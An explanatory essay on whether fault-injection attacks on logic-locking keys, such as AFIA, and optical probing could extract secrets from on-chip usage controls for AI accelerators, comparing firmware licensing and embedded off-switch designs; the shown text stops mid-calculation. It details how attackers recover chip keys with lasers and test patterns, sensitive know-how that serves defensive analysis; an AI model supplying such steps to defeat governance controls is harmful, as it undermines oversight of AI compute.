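# Fault injection against secret keys in AI chips: whether stuck-at attacks from logic-locking research carry over to on-chip usage controls

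## Chip keys, logic locking and on-chip usage controls

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Several proposals for governing AI would build in a usage control, a function that limits, licenses or reports what the chip does (mostly called a "hardware-enabled mechanism" in the policy literature). Some of these designs rely on a secret key stored inside the chip. But the party that the control restrains owns the chip, and can take it out of the server, put it on a laboratory bench and try to extract the key.

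Research on logic locking, a different technique, suggests one way to attack the secret key behind an on-chip usage control. A locked chip computes correctly only while it holds the right secret key. In *AFIA*, Zhong, Jain and colleagues (2022) described an attack that recovers such keys by forcing some key bits to fixed values and watching the chip's outputs. They say it can break any locking technique that relies on a stored key. Whether it would also work on a usage control's key depends on how similar the two kinds of key are.

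### Gates, netlists and registers

A digital chip computes with gates, small circuits connected by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. A gate takes one or more of these values as input and outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and an inverter outputs the opposite of its single input. Logic locking uses the XOR gate most, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A chip's netlist is the full list of its gates and the wires between them. Anyone who has the netlist can simulate the chip, copy it, or work out what each part is for.

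Gates have no memory, so designers place registers between blocks of them. Registers are small storage cells that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Zhong and colleagues assume that the key is stored in tamper-proof permanent memory while the chip is off. When the chip starts, the circuit copies the key into key registers, one for each binary digit, or key bit. In a locked circuit, each key bit then drives a wire that runs directly into the logic.

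### Locking a circuit with one gate

To lock a circuit, a designer picks a wire, cuts it and inserts an XOR gate. One input of the gate takes the old signal and the other takes a key bit. The output carries on along the old path. Four cases cover everything the gate can do:

| Signal on the wire | Key bit | Output of the XOR gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | signal unchanged |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | signal unchanged |
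| 0 | 1 | 1 | signal inverted |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | signal inverted |

An XOR key gate passes its signal unchanged when the key bit is 0 and inverts it when the key bit is 1, which gives the rest of the circuit a wrong value. With an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs agree, the correct key bit is 1. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a lock this simple, the type of gate reveals the key bit. Designers therefore use software to rearrange the logic around the key gates, but machine-learning attacks can now defeat much of this protection.

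Zhong and Guin (2022), in *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting the SAT Attack*, give a slightly larger example. Their circuit has four inputs and outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1:

y = x₀x₁ + x₂x₃

Here a product stands for AND and the plus sign for OR. The locked version has a key gate on each branch (⊕ is XOR):

y′ = (x₀x₁ ⊕ k₀) + (NOT(x₂x₃) ⊕ k₁)

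The second branch carries an extra inversion, so the correct value of k₁ is 1 even though the gate is an XOR. The correct key is 01. With the key 00, the output is wrong for the 12 of 16 possible inputs where at least one of x₀ and x₁ is 0, and correct for the other four.

A wrong key in a locked circuit changes the output only for some inputs, so an attacker who wants to learn a particular key bit has to choose inputs that make the output depend on it. Engineers call this sensitising the bit. With k₀ at its correct value of 0, setting x₀ to 0 holds the first branch at 0, and the output then depends directly on k₁. If k₀ were 1, the same inputs would hold the first branch at 1, and k₁ would have no effect on the output. Key bits can block one another in this way, and designers have used this deliberately.

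Pearce (2026) says in lecture slides that a wrong key should change half of the output bits. If no bits change, the lock does nothing, and if all of them change, an attacker can recover the correct output by inverting every bit.

### Why designers lock chips

Most chip companies don't own a factory, so they send a finished layout to a foundry, which then has everything it needs to make extra chips. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) distinguishes two resulting threats. One is overproduction, in which the foundry makes and sells extra chips without the designer's consent. The other is piracy, in which anyone in the supply chain might use, alter or resell the design itself.

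The field of logic locking dates from *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits", by Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov. Under their scheme, every chip must be activated with an external key that only the holder of the design rights can generate. The foundry makes the locked chips and ships them to the designer, who loads the key into each one. According to *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017), the scheme also uses an additional key, unique to each chip, to guard against overproduction. The same paper states that the key register must sit in read-proof memory, so that nobody can take the chip apart, image it and see the key. This assumption matters a good deal for the comparison with usage controls.

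A method closer to a modern usage control had appeared a few months earlier. In October 2007, according to the news article *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008), Koushanfar, Yousra Alkabani and Miodrag Potkonjak presented a way to check a chip continuously while it ran and to enable or disable it online. The method tied the control to tiny physical differences between chips, a sort of fingerprint.

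### The SAT attack and what followed

Guessing a key outright is hopeless. Azar, Kamali and colleagues (2019), in *Threats on Logic Locking*, take a small circuit with 20 input pins and 80 key gates and count 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of input and key. Attackers soon found shorter routes. The first came from factory testing: find inputs that sensitise one key bit to an output, apply them to a working chip bought on the open market, and read the bit off. The effort grows only in proportion to the number of key bits. Designers answered by placing key gates where they would block one another as much as possible. (Injected faults later offered attackers a way to hold the blocking bits still.)

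Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, then tested six published locking schemes and found all six vulnerable, decrypting 418 of 441 locked circuits (95%). Their attack uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip, but does not physically interfere with the chip. The solver finds an input for which two different keys make the netlist produce different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the working chip and records the correct output. The solver then rules out every key that gives a wrong output for that input, including at least one of the two. These steps repeat until all the remaining keys produce the same outputs for every input, at which point any of them will unlock the circuit.

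The next generation of schemes, including SARLock and Anti-SAT, aimed to slow the solver by letting each input rule out only one wrong key, so the number of rounds again doubles with every added key bit. As a result, a wrong key spoils the output for very few inputs, far fewer than Pearce's half. Azar and colleagues describe how attackers exploited this. Some located the locking block and removed it. Others loaded a random key, found the few inputs on which it failed, and added a small circuit to correct those outputs. Designers then combined old and new locks, and attacks on the combinations followed.

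Karn and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that researchers had challenged most published logic-locking schemes. The dominant attacks now predict the key from the structure of the netlist, so they do not need a working chip. One of them, MuxLink, reached up to 100% accuracy on a scheme designed so that its gate types would reveal nothing about the key. Because attacks on locked logic succeed so often, one more success is weak evidence about the security of keys in other settings. AFIA deserves separate attention because it does not depend on a weakness in a particular locking scheme. Zhong and colleagues asked whether a scheme that fully resisted the SAT attack would be secure, and they attacked the stored key physically.

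### Stuck-at faults in factory testing

The "A" in AFIA comes from ATPG, or automatic test pattern generation, the software that chip makers use to look for manufacturing defects. Because test engineers cannot model the physics of every possible flaw, they assume that one wire is permanently 0 or 1, regardless of the signal driving it, and search for inputs that would make such a chip's output differ from a good chip's. The assumed defect is called a stuck-at fault, and the set of inputs that exposes it is called a test pattern.

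Suppose the wire that carries x₀x₁ in the unlocked four-input circuit is stuck at 0. Setting x₀ and x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 exposes the defect, since a good chip outputs 1 and the defective one outputs 0. Some wires have no test pattern because their value never affects any output. Engineers call faults on those wires redundant and ignore them.

The stuck-at model is crude, but it can represent several kinds of fault. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a paper on faults in hardware that detects malware, gives as examples shorted wires, broken wires, latched glitches and components that no longer switch because of age.

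Registers make a chip harder to test because its outputs depend on what the registers hold as well as on its inputs. Designers therefore link the registers into a scan chain, wiring that lets a tester load values into the registers and read the results back. Each register then serves as an extra input and an extra output, so the tester can treat the chip as if it contained only logic gates. An attacker would want the same access. Zhong and colleagues mention a design that stops anyone from scanning out a chip's internal state after activation, as well as attacks on locks built around the scan chain.

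Finding a test pattern and finding a key bit are nearly the same problem. An engineer can route a suspect wire through an AND gate whose other input is a key bit. The signal then passes normally if the key bit is 1, and the wire behaves as though stuck at 0 if the key bit is 0. An input that distinguishes the two key values is therefore a test pattern for the stuck-at-0 fault. Zhong and Guin ran the SAT attack on circuits modified in this way. For each fault that commercial test software had given up on, they either found a test pattern or showed that the fault was redundant. Both researchers also worked on AFIA, which uses the same relation in reverse, to recover key bits with test patterns.

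### How injected faults differ from the model

A stuck-at fault is a theoretical model in which a wire chosen by the engineer holds a fixed value for as long as the calculation requires. An injected fault is a real disturbance, such as a laser or voltage pulse, that forces a wrong value in a working chip. Zhong and colleagues define the two separately. They compute their test patterns using stuck-at faults and then have to inject real faults into the chip.

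Real faults may not last. *CHAOS* (2026), which presents a fault simulator, distinguishes transient faults, which pass, from permanent ones such as a burnt-out transistor. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) adds a case between the two, the persistent fault, which leaves the chip undamaged but keeps a stored bit wrong until something overwrites it or the system resets. For a key register, this is probably the closest physical counterpart of a stuck-at fault, as long as the circuit does not reload the key.

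The attacker must also hit the right part of the chip. *SoK*, an introductory survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), explains that a change in supply voltage affects the entire chip, whereas a laser can act on a small area. It estimates success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage disturbances, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a different published experiment, so the comparison is rough. Fault injection can also damage the chip, a risk *SoK* alludes to when describing electromagnetic injection.

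An attack derived in the stuck-at model therefore assumes that the attacker can physically hold the right registers at the right values throughout the test while the chip keeps working.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

In a locked circuit the key completes the logic. A usage control mostly needs keys for cryptography, where they do a different job.

In secret-key cryptography, both parties use the same key to authenticate messages to each other, so anyone who steals it can forge messages. Public-key cryptography uses a secret signing key to produce signatures and a matching verification key to check them. The verification key cannot produce signatures, so it can be public, but the copy inside the chip must stay unaltered, because an attacker who replaced it with their own could sign licences that the chip would accept. A chip that proves its identity needs a secret device key, while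 one that only checks licences may not need one.

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. A remote party can check the signature and learn, for example, that the chip runs approved firmware.

The root of trust is the small protected part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. If an attacker controls that part, the chip's attestations cannot be trusted.

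*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how these pieces might fit together. A security module on each accelerator would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses licensing, verifiable reports on training runs and location verification. Location verification has become a key proposal for enforcing export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department set security mechanisms for exported advanced chips, according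 to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Act was still only a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's defence bill.

CNAS found that much of the technology needed for on-chip usage controls already ships in commercial chips, but manufacturers do not typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against physical attack by opponents who might include states, which is much harder to achieve than keeping out malicious software.

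### The same dependence on a key, a different opponent

Logic locking and usage controls both make a chip's usefulness depend on a key. An EPIC chip that nobody has activated and an accelerator whose licence has lapsed both have working hardware that cannot be used for its intended purpose. Because of this similarity, an attack on logic locking might also threaten usage controls.

Logic locking protects a chip design from its manufacturer. The foundry has the layout and can extract the netlist from it, but it doesn't have the key. Logic locking is not meant to protect against ordinary customers, since the designer activates the chip before selling it. In most published attacks that use a working chip, the attacker buys the chip.

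A usage control restricts that customer. The chip's designer now wants the control to hold and may even issue the licences. The customer has working hardware from the start, possibly thousands of copies, but does not automatically have the netlist. Zhong and colleagues note that a reverse engineer can reconstruct one by taking a finished chip apart layer by layer, but the foundry in their scenario receives it in order to make the chip.

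## The view that injected faults can recover any stored key

Zhong and colleagues claim that the fault injection attack AFIA can break any lock that relies on a stored key. They argue that a locked chip needs its key while it runs, so an attacker with the right equipment can disturb the key in the running chip. They also argue that each key bit must affect an output under some input, since otherwise it would lock nothing, and that this input lets the attacker see the bit's value at the output.

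### How key bits mask one another

The idea goes back to key sensitisation, an early attack that reads key bits one at a time at the outputs of a working chip. *Security Analysis of Logic Obfuscation* (Rajendran, Pino, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2012) described the attack and proposed a defence, strong logic locking, which places key gates in pairs so that neither key bit reaches an output unless the attacker knows the other.

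The locked circuit with four inputs and the correct key 01 shows how masking works:

y′ = (x₀x₁ ⊕ k₀) + (NOT(x₂x₃) ⊕ k₁)

To read k₁, an attacker must hold the first branch at 0, since a 1 there fixes the output at 1. Without knowing k₀, they can't tell which inputs will hold it there. With two key bits, they can try all four combinations of the signals entering the key gates. Only one combination gives an output of 0, and it reveals both key bits. With n key bits that all mask one another, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which Zhong and colleagues give as the worst case for key sensitisation against such a lock.

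An injected fault gets around this. If the attacker forces the register for k₀ to 1, they still don't know the real k₀, but they know the circuit is now using 1, and that is enough to choose the inputs.

| Register for k₀ | Inputs | First branch | Output | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undisturbed (holds 0) | x₀ = x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1, whatever k₁ is | k₁ stays hidden |
| forced to 1 | x₀ = x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 0 | NOT k₁, here 0 | k₁ is 1 |
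| back to its stored value | x₀ = 0, x₂ = 0 | k₀ | k₀, here 0 | k₀ is 0 |

The last test needs no fault, because by then the attacker knows k₁ and can choose inputs that hold the second branch at 0. Recovering this key takes two test patterns and one injected fault.

An earlier attack called CLIC-A also generated test patterns but did not inject faults, so it had to guess the masking bits and check each guess against the chip. Zhong and colleagues give an example with six key bits that all mask one another, where CLIC-A may need 32 test patterns and AFIA needs six. The number of patterns CLIC-A needs in the worst case doubles with each added bit.

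### From the 2020 attack to AFIA

*ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking* (Jain, Rahman and Guin, 2020) uses differential fault analysis, which compares the outputs of two runs that differ only in their injected faults. For each key bit, the attacker forces every key register to 1, applies a test pattern and records the output. The attacker then repeats the test with every key register except the target bit's forced to 1. The target bit is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ.

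With K key bits, the first measurement takes K faults and the second takes K − 1, so each bit costs 2K − 1 faults. The whole key costs

K(2K − 1) = 2K² − K

which comes to 32,640 faults for a 128-bit key.

AFIA drops the first measurement. The attacker has the netlist, so software can predict the output for each value of the target bit, and a single test on the chip shows which value is correct. The attacker does not force bits that have already been recovered, because the chip holds their correct values and the attacker now knows them. Of the unknown bits, the attacker forces only those that would mask the target. Part of this method predates 2022. Jain's July 2020 thesis, *Novel Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking using ATPG*, already included sensitising key bits to read them directly at an output.

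In the worst case every key bit masks every other. The first bit then takes K − 1 faults, the second K − 2, and the last none:

(K − 1) + (K − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = K(K − 1)/2

For 128 bits that is 8,128 faults, about a quarter of the figure for the 2020 attack.

The attack needs at most K test patterns, one per bit. Some patterns expose several bits at once, when those bits affect different outputs. The proof draws on factory testing, where every stuck-at fault has a test pattern unless the wire is redundant. The wire from a key bit cannot be redundant, because the designer put it there to change what the circuit computes. Zhong and colleagues reject fault-tolerant design as a defence for the same reason. If backup logic cancelled the effect of a key bit, either value would give the correct output and the bit would protect nothing.

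They also state that the number of faults is linear in K on average. To derive this they divide the circuit into logic cones. The cone of an output is all the logic that can affect it, and a key bit outside the cone cannot mask one inside it. Suppose that K key bits are spread evenly over N cones with almost no overlap, so that each cone holds a = K/N bits. Applying the worst-case formula to each cone gives

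N × a(a − 1)/2 = K(a − 1)/2

This total grows in proportion to K only if a stays the same. Because a circuit has a fixed number of outputs, a longer key puts more key bits in each cone, and the total grows roughly with K². The assumption about overlap is also doubtful, since Zhong and colleagues themselves observe that most key bits lie where several cones intersect.

### Fault counts on benchmark circuits

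The published counts are for benchmark circuits, small public designs that researchers lock in different ways in order to compare schemes. A selection shows how much they vary:

| Circuit and type of lock | Key bits | Faults, 2020 attack | Faults, AFIA | AFIA faults per key bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432, random placement | 32 | 2,016 | 48 | 1.5 |
| c432, random placement | 128 | 32,640 | 1,085 | 8.5 |
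| c2670, random placement | 128 | 32,640 | 520 | 4.1 |
| c1355, strong locking | 128 | 32,640 | 1,419 | 11.1 |
| c5315, strong locking | 128 | 32,640 | 3,469 | 27.1 |
| c7552, strong locking | 128 | 32,640 | 188 | 1.5 |
| b14, stripped functionality | 128 | 32,640 | 8,128 | 63.5 |

The linear average does not describe these results well. On c432, a key four times as long needs about 23 times as many faults. That circuit has only seven outputs, and the formula predicts about 1,106 faults for 128 bits spread evenly over seven cones, close to the actual 1,085. But c2670 has 140 outputs, so an even spread would put at most one key bit in each cone and require no faults, whereas AFIA needs 520. Strong locking usually raises the count, as on c5315, where random placement needs only 282 faults. On c7552 strong locking lowers it, and random placement needs 334.

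The last row of the table matters most for the claim that AFIA breaks any lock. It covers stripped-functionality locking, which designers developed to resist the SAT attack. This scheme sends every key bit through one block of logic, so all the bits depend on one another, which is exactly AFIA's worst case. Even then, the count rises with the square of the key length, while guessing takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. If an attacker can inject faults reliably, the placement of the key gates can slow the attack but not make it infeasible.

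### What the attacker needs

Jain and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both have in mind an untrusted foundry or a skilled reverse engineer. This attacker needs:

- the locked netlist
- a working chip that the designer has activated
- equipment for injecting faults
- the location of the key memory, from which they can trace the key registers in the netlist
- access to the chip's test mode, so that they can reach its internal registers through the scan chain.

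Of the things the attack needs, test access is the one lock designers have tried hardest to take away. In AFIA, the attacker first forces the key registers and then switches the chip into test mode, so the forced values have to survive the switch. Zhong and colleagues consider a design that scrambles its scan chain with another secret. They argue that an attacker could force the registers holding this secret too, but they report no experiment on it.

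Jain and colleagues also say that they consider only countermeasures that belong to logic locking, and leave out any that prevent or detect fault injection. So when they and Zhong and colleagues describe the attack as working "even if all the existing countermeasures are in place", they can only mean countermeasures within logic locking. The claim doesn't cover a chip that detects tampering and erases its key, and a chip with a serious usage control might well do this.

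### Whether the faults must be precise

Zhong and colleagues say that "precise control is not necessary" because the attacker targets all the key registers at once. This is true of the first measurement in the 2020 attack, which forces every register to 1. But the second measurement does require precise control, since the attacker has to force 127 registers of a 128-bit key and leave the remaining one at its stored value. AFIA omits the first measurement, and any fault it needs must be selective, because a disturbance that hit every register would overwrite the bit the attacker wants to read.

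The faults must also force each masking bit to the value for which the software computed the test pattern. A fault that only flips a register doesn't help, because the opposite of an unknown value is still unknown.

Jain and colleagues chose a laser because it offers the most precision in space and time, but they acknowledge that a single laser can inject only one fault at once. Their solution is to move it from one register to the next. The first forced value must then hold until the final one is in place, and every injection has to work. If each injection independently succeeded 99% of the time, a run of 127 would succeed about 28% of the time, and a run of 11 (the average per key bit for c1355) about 90%. An undetected miss could give the wrong value for the target bit, and AFIA would then rely on that value when computing later patterns. The attacker can repeat tests and check the finished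 key against the working chip, so misses probably slow the attack more than they defeat it, but the published counts don't include repeats.

Zhong and colleagues also allow for faults that software causes without special hardware, but they say this works only on registers and memory that software can reach. On balance, the attack needs precise faults. Whether anyone can place them on a modern accelerator is a separate question about physics and chip layout.

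### What the laser experiments showed

The physical evidence comes from a Kintex-7, an FPGA, which is a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture. Jain and colleagues loaded locked benchmark circuits into it and forced the key registers with a laser. They report recovering the entire key from every circuit they tried:

| Circuit | Type of lock | Key bits |
|---|---|---|
| c432 | random placement | 32 |
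| c2670 | random placement | 128 |
| c1355 | strong locking | 128 |
| c1908 | strong locking | 128 |
| not named | stripped functionality plus random placement | 40 + 40 |

This is good evidence that the principle works on real hardware. We can learn little from it about how much time and effort the attack takes, because Jain and colleagues don't report the success rate of the injections, the number of failed attempts or the time needed to recover a key. These figures are important because Zhong and colleagues later put the number of faults this attack needs for a 128-bit key at 32,640, and the laser injects them one at a time.

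Zhong and colleagues describe the same equipment and the same model of FPGA, and say that they injected faults into various locked circuits. They don't say which keys they recovered or how often an injection worked. They got their fault counts from software, by generating the test patterns and counting the key bits that an attacker would have to hold fixed. They treat an attack as guaranteed to succeed if a pattern can be generated, but that is true only if every injected fault works as intended.

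The conditions also favoured the attacker. The 2020 team put the circuits into the FPGA themselves, so they had the exact netlist, and they switched off the optimisation that would have rearranged the gates. They also built in a connection for sending inputs and collecting outputs. These choices are acceptable in a demonstration of principle, but they leave out the work of getting a netlist and test access for a chip somebody else designed.

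### Fa-SAT and simulated faults

*Fa-SAT* (Limaye, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2021) describes a second fault-based attack on logic locking, which places a stuck-at fault in the netlist given to the SAT solver. It aims to break compound locks, which combine one scheme that resists the solver with another that hides the lock's structure. Despite its name, the attack is not further support for physical fault injection, because it uses no laser or voltage pulse on the chip. The paper makes this distinction explicitly in a footnote.

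The simulated fault holds one wire at a constant value, which removes some of the logic around it and may let the solver find the key quickly. Limaye and colleagues try one wire after another, give the solver between 10 and 90 seconds each time, and check any key it returns against the outputs of a working chip. In one small example, a well-placed fault cut the number of solver rounds from 14 to five. They recovered the correct key in all 228 locked designs they tested, although in the worst case the right wire was the 22,382nd they tried.

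Fa-SAT is strong evidence against the security of the compound locks it targets. It provides no further evidence that an attacker can force values in a real key register, which its attack does not require.

### Reading the key without faults

Logic locking usually assumes a tamper-proof key memory. Rahman, Tajik and colleagues argue in *The Key is Left under the Mat* (2020) that such a memory protects much less than designers think. Even if nobody could read it while the chip is off, the key must still be loaded into the key registers, where it stays unchanged for as long as the chip runs. Encrypting the memory does not help, because the chip must then store the decryption key somewhere.

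Rahman and colleagues showed the weakness by optical probing, in which a microscope shines light through the back of the chip and measures the reflection, which varies with the electrical activity of the transistors. On a 28-nanometre FPGA, they read an eight-bit key from a small test circuit and a 32-bit key from a locked benchmark of 596 gates, without using the layout. Key registers can be identified because their contents, unlike those of ordinary data registers, stay the same whatever inputs the chip receives.

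Rahman and colleagues estimate that a suitable microscope rents for about $300 an hour with an operator. An end user without the layout would need at most eight working days on it to find the registers, so the search would cost less than $20,000. They expect the time to grow only linearly with the length of the key, though they tested nothing close to the size of a commercial processor.

This is a better argument than AFIA for the view that no stored key is safe. Rahman and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who is an end user with a chip bought on the market, and the owner of an accelerator with a usage control is in much the same position. The attack doesn't require the netlist, test patterns or a key bit that affects an output in a predictable way. Rahman and colleagues also point out that keeping a key secret on a chip is an old problem in cryptographic hardware, where the same weakness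 arises.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Optical probing needs repeated measurements, so a chip can hinder it by counting restarts and erasing the key after too many. An attacker without the layout may learn the bits but not their order. Designers could also cover the back of the chip with a monitored opaque layer, add sensors or light-scattering structures, surround the key registers with dummies, or fill them with random values while the locked block is idle. Rahman and colleagues think a foundry could deactivate the protections built into the circuit, but that these would be more effective against end users. This is mildly encouraging for usage controls, since the chip's owner is an end user.

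M. Tanjidur Rahman, the first author, also worked on the 2020 fault attack and on AFIA. The physical demonstrations behind this view therefore come from overlapping teams at Auburn University and the University of Florida, and all were done on FPGAs.

### Defences since AFIA

Zhong and colleagues ended their paper by announcing future work on a lock that would prevent AFIA. Much of the work on new locks since then has considered other attackers. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) distinguishes two main threat models, one in which the attacker has a working chip and one in which they don't. One critical concern listed in *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) is that a compromised key may expose the complete design.

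Karn and colleagues change more of the circuit. They represent each gate as a binary digit, encrypt the string of digits with the standard cipher AES, and build a scrambled circuit from the result. A second circuit then corrects its outputs. The chip doesn't hold the AES key because it never has to decrypt anything, but it still needs two key bits for every output to control how the two circuits connect. They tested the design only against attackers who have no working chip, so their results don't help settle the dispute over injected faults.

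Another approach is to put a cipher between the stored key and the key gates. *SubLock* (2024) lists an earlier design that added an AES circuit to strong locking to stop both sensitisation and the SAT attack. It notes that the AES circuit takes up a lot of space and that the design is vulnerable to another attack, which analyses logic cones.

Locks whose key changes over time are a more direct obstacle. *K-Gate Lock* (Lopez, 2025) applies several keys to the same key inputs at different times, and *Cute-Lock* (2025) uses a counter to do something similar. Both locks mainly target attackers who query a working chip, such as those who use a SAT solver, but they would also complicate AFIA, which relies on each key bit keeping the same value from test to test. Zhong and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest that AFIA could be extended to locks whose effect takes more than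 one clock cycle to appear, if the attacker controls the timing of the faults precisely, but they leave this to future work.

*Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most developed of these schemes. A 128-bit secret key starts a keystream generator, a circuit that produces a new set of unpredictable bits every clock cycle, and these bits drive the key gates. An attacker who read the wire into a key gate would learn one bit of the keystream at one moment, and would still have to work back to the secret key.

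Tambe and colleagues tested that last step against a simulated SAT attacker who had the netlist, the design of the generator and the keystream bits that reached the key gates over a number of cycles. When a circuit had many key gates and exposed many fresh bits in each cycle, moving the gates deeper into the logic did not stop a solver from extracting the secret key. When they limited the number of different keystream bits in use per cycle to seven, the solver ran out of time without finding the key. A timeout is weaker evidence than a proof, and the tests covered three small benchmark circuits. The chip must also still hold the secret key to start the generator. The evaluation covers solvers and attempts to remove the lock, but not injected faults or optical probing aimed at where that key is held.

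Two works found that logic locking can endanger other secrets on the same chip. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) gives an example in which loading the wrong locking key into a locked cipher circuit opened a path through the added gates that carried a bit of the encryption key to an output. The correct locking key restored the normal function. *Secure cryptographic hardware* (2025), a doctoral-level study of locked ciphers, reports that incorrect unlocking made fault attacks on various ciphers possible or consistently easier, and that in some cases an attacker needed no faults. It recommends keeping the cipher's key out of the locking circuitry. A usage control would face this danger only if its designer had also locked the logic that performs the cryptography.

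## The view that a usage control need not store a secret

AFIA and optical probing both give the attacker a secret key. Designers of usage controls can reasonably reply that many controls don't need one. A chip that only checks licences holds a verification key, which the manufacturer could publish without weakening the control. An attacker who took the chip apart and read every bit would learn only that public key.

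The regulator keeps the secret key used to sign licences. The view that a usage control need not store a secret is therefore right for proposed controls in which the chip only receives instructions, but wrong for those in which the chip must also prove something to a distant party.

### Offline licensing in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes nearly the simplest design possible. It changes only the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, so manufacturers could add it to accelerators they have already sold.

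An accelerator would stop computing unless it had an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that states how many clock cycles the chip may run, which chip it is for, and the licence's serial number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The scheme is "offline" because the chip itself needs no internet connection. Its owner can fetch the file some other way.

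When the chip starts, the firmware checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, grants a sensible allowance, and carries a genuine signature. If all four checks pass, the firmware records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

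None of these values is secret. Petrie wants the owner to be able to read the chip's identity number, because the owner has to quote it when asking for a licence. But several of the values must stay unaltered. If owners could change the identity number, they could use one licence on thousands of chips, and erasing the record of used licences would let them reuse a licence indefinitely.

The regulator's verification key is stored in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. At start-up the chip checks the manufacturer's signature, a step called secure boot, and the check would fail if anyone had replaced the regulator's key. The chip therefore relies on two verification keys, with the manufacturer's protecting the regulator's. It also needs a counter that can only go up, so that nobody can load older firmware that has no licence check.

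The chip needs a secret only for an optional feature, attestation. The regulator may want evidence that owners have installed the new firmware and are not hoarding licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To provide this evidence, the chip would sign a report about itself with a secret device key. Petrie rates attestation as of medium importance, and secure boot and protection against old firmware as of high importance. The licence check works without the device key, but the regulator would then have to trust the owners or send inspectors.

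Petrie guesses that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and infers from public documents that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has the necessary security features. Licensing a chip's functions is also an established business. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already have. Petrie concedes, however, that the firmware design could not withstand physical attack without hardware changes.

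### How the embedded off-switch works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the check out of the firmware and builds it into the circuit many times over. Thousands of small security blocks would sit among the accelerator's ordinary logic. Each would check licences independently and control some small but necessary part of the chip's work. A single block works as follows:

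1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. It generates a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, and sends it out of the chip. The owner would probably pass it on to the authoriser, which might be a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone. The signing key never enters the chip.
4. The owner returns the licence to the block, which checks the signature against its verification key and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
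5. If the licence is valid, the block raises its usage allowance by a fixed amount.
6. Every operation that the block permits costs one unit. At zero, the block refuses to do its part until a new licence arrives.

This is a dead man's switch, which cuts off unless somebody keeps renewing permission. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. The regulator can stop such a chip by letting its permission expire.

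The nonce replaces the firmware design's memory of used licences. An old licence carries an old nonce, so the block rejects it. Petrie suggests random nonces of 128 bits, from a generator that one published design builds with only 70 transistors. The risk is that a new nonce happens to match one for which a licence already exists. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years, the number of licences is

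10⁶ × 10⁴ × 2 × 5 × 365 ≈ 3.65 × 10¹³

There are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁵. (Petrie's calculation uses 1,000 blocks per chip, but the total of 36 trillion licences implies 10,000.) The nonce is not a secret, and the chip sends it out openly. It only has to be fresh, and Petrie would combine several sources of randomness so that an attacker who interfered with one could not make the chip repeat old nonces.

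The verification key would be built into the circuit during manufacture. Petrie prefers this to writing the key in afterwards, when someone could load the wrong one by accident or on purpose.

Petrie's example of what a block might control is a switch that sends a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If a few such switches stop working, the computation around them goes wrong. The off-switch therefore resembles logic locking in that the chip gives useless results unless a condition holds. With AFIA, an attacker works out a lock's key bits from their effect on the outputs. The bits of a verification key also affect the outputs, but the attacker already knows them.

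### The size of 10,000 blocks

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. It uses ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, and compact versions need fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors:

40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one block

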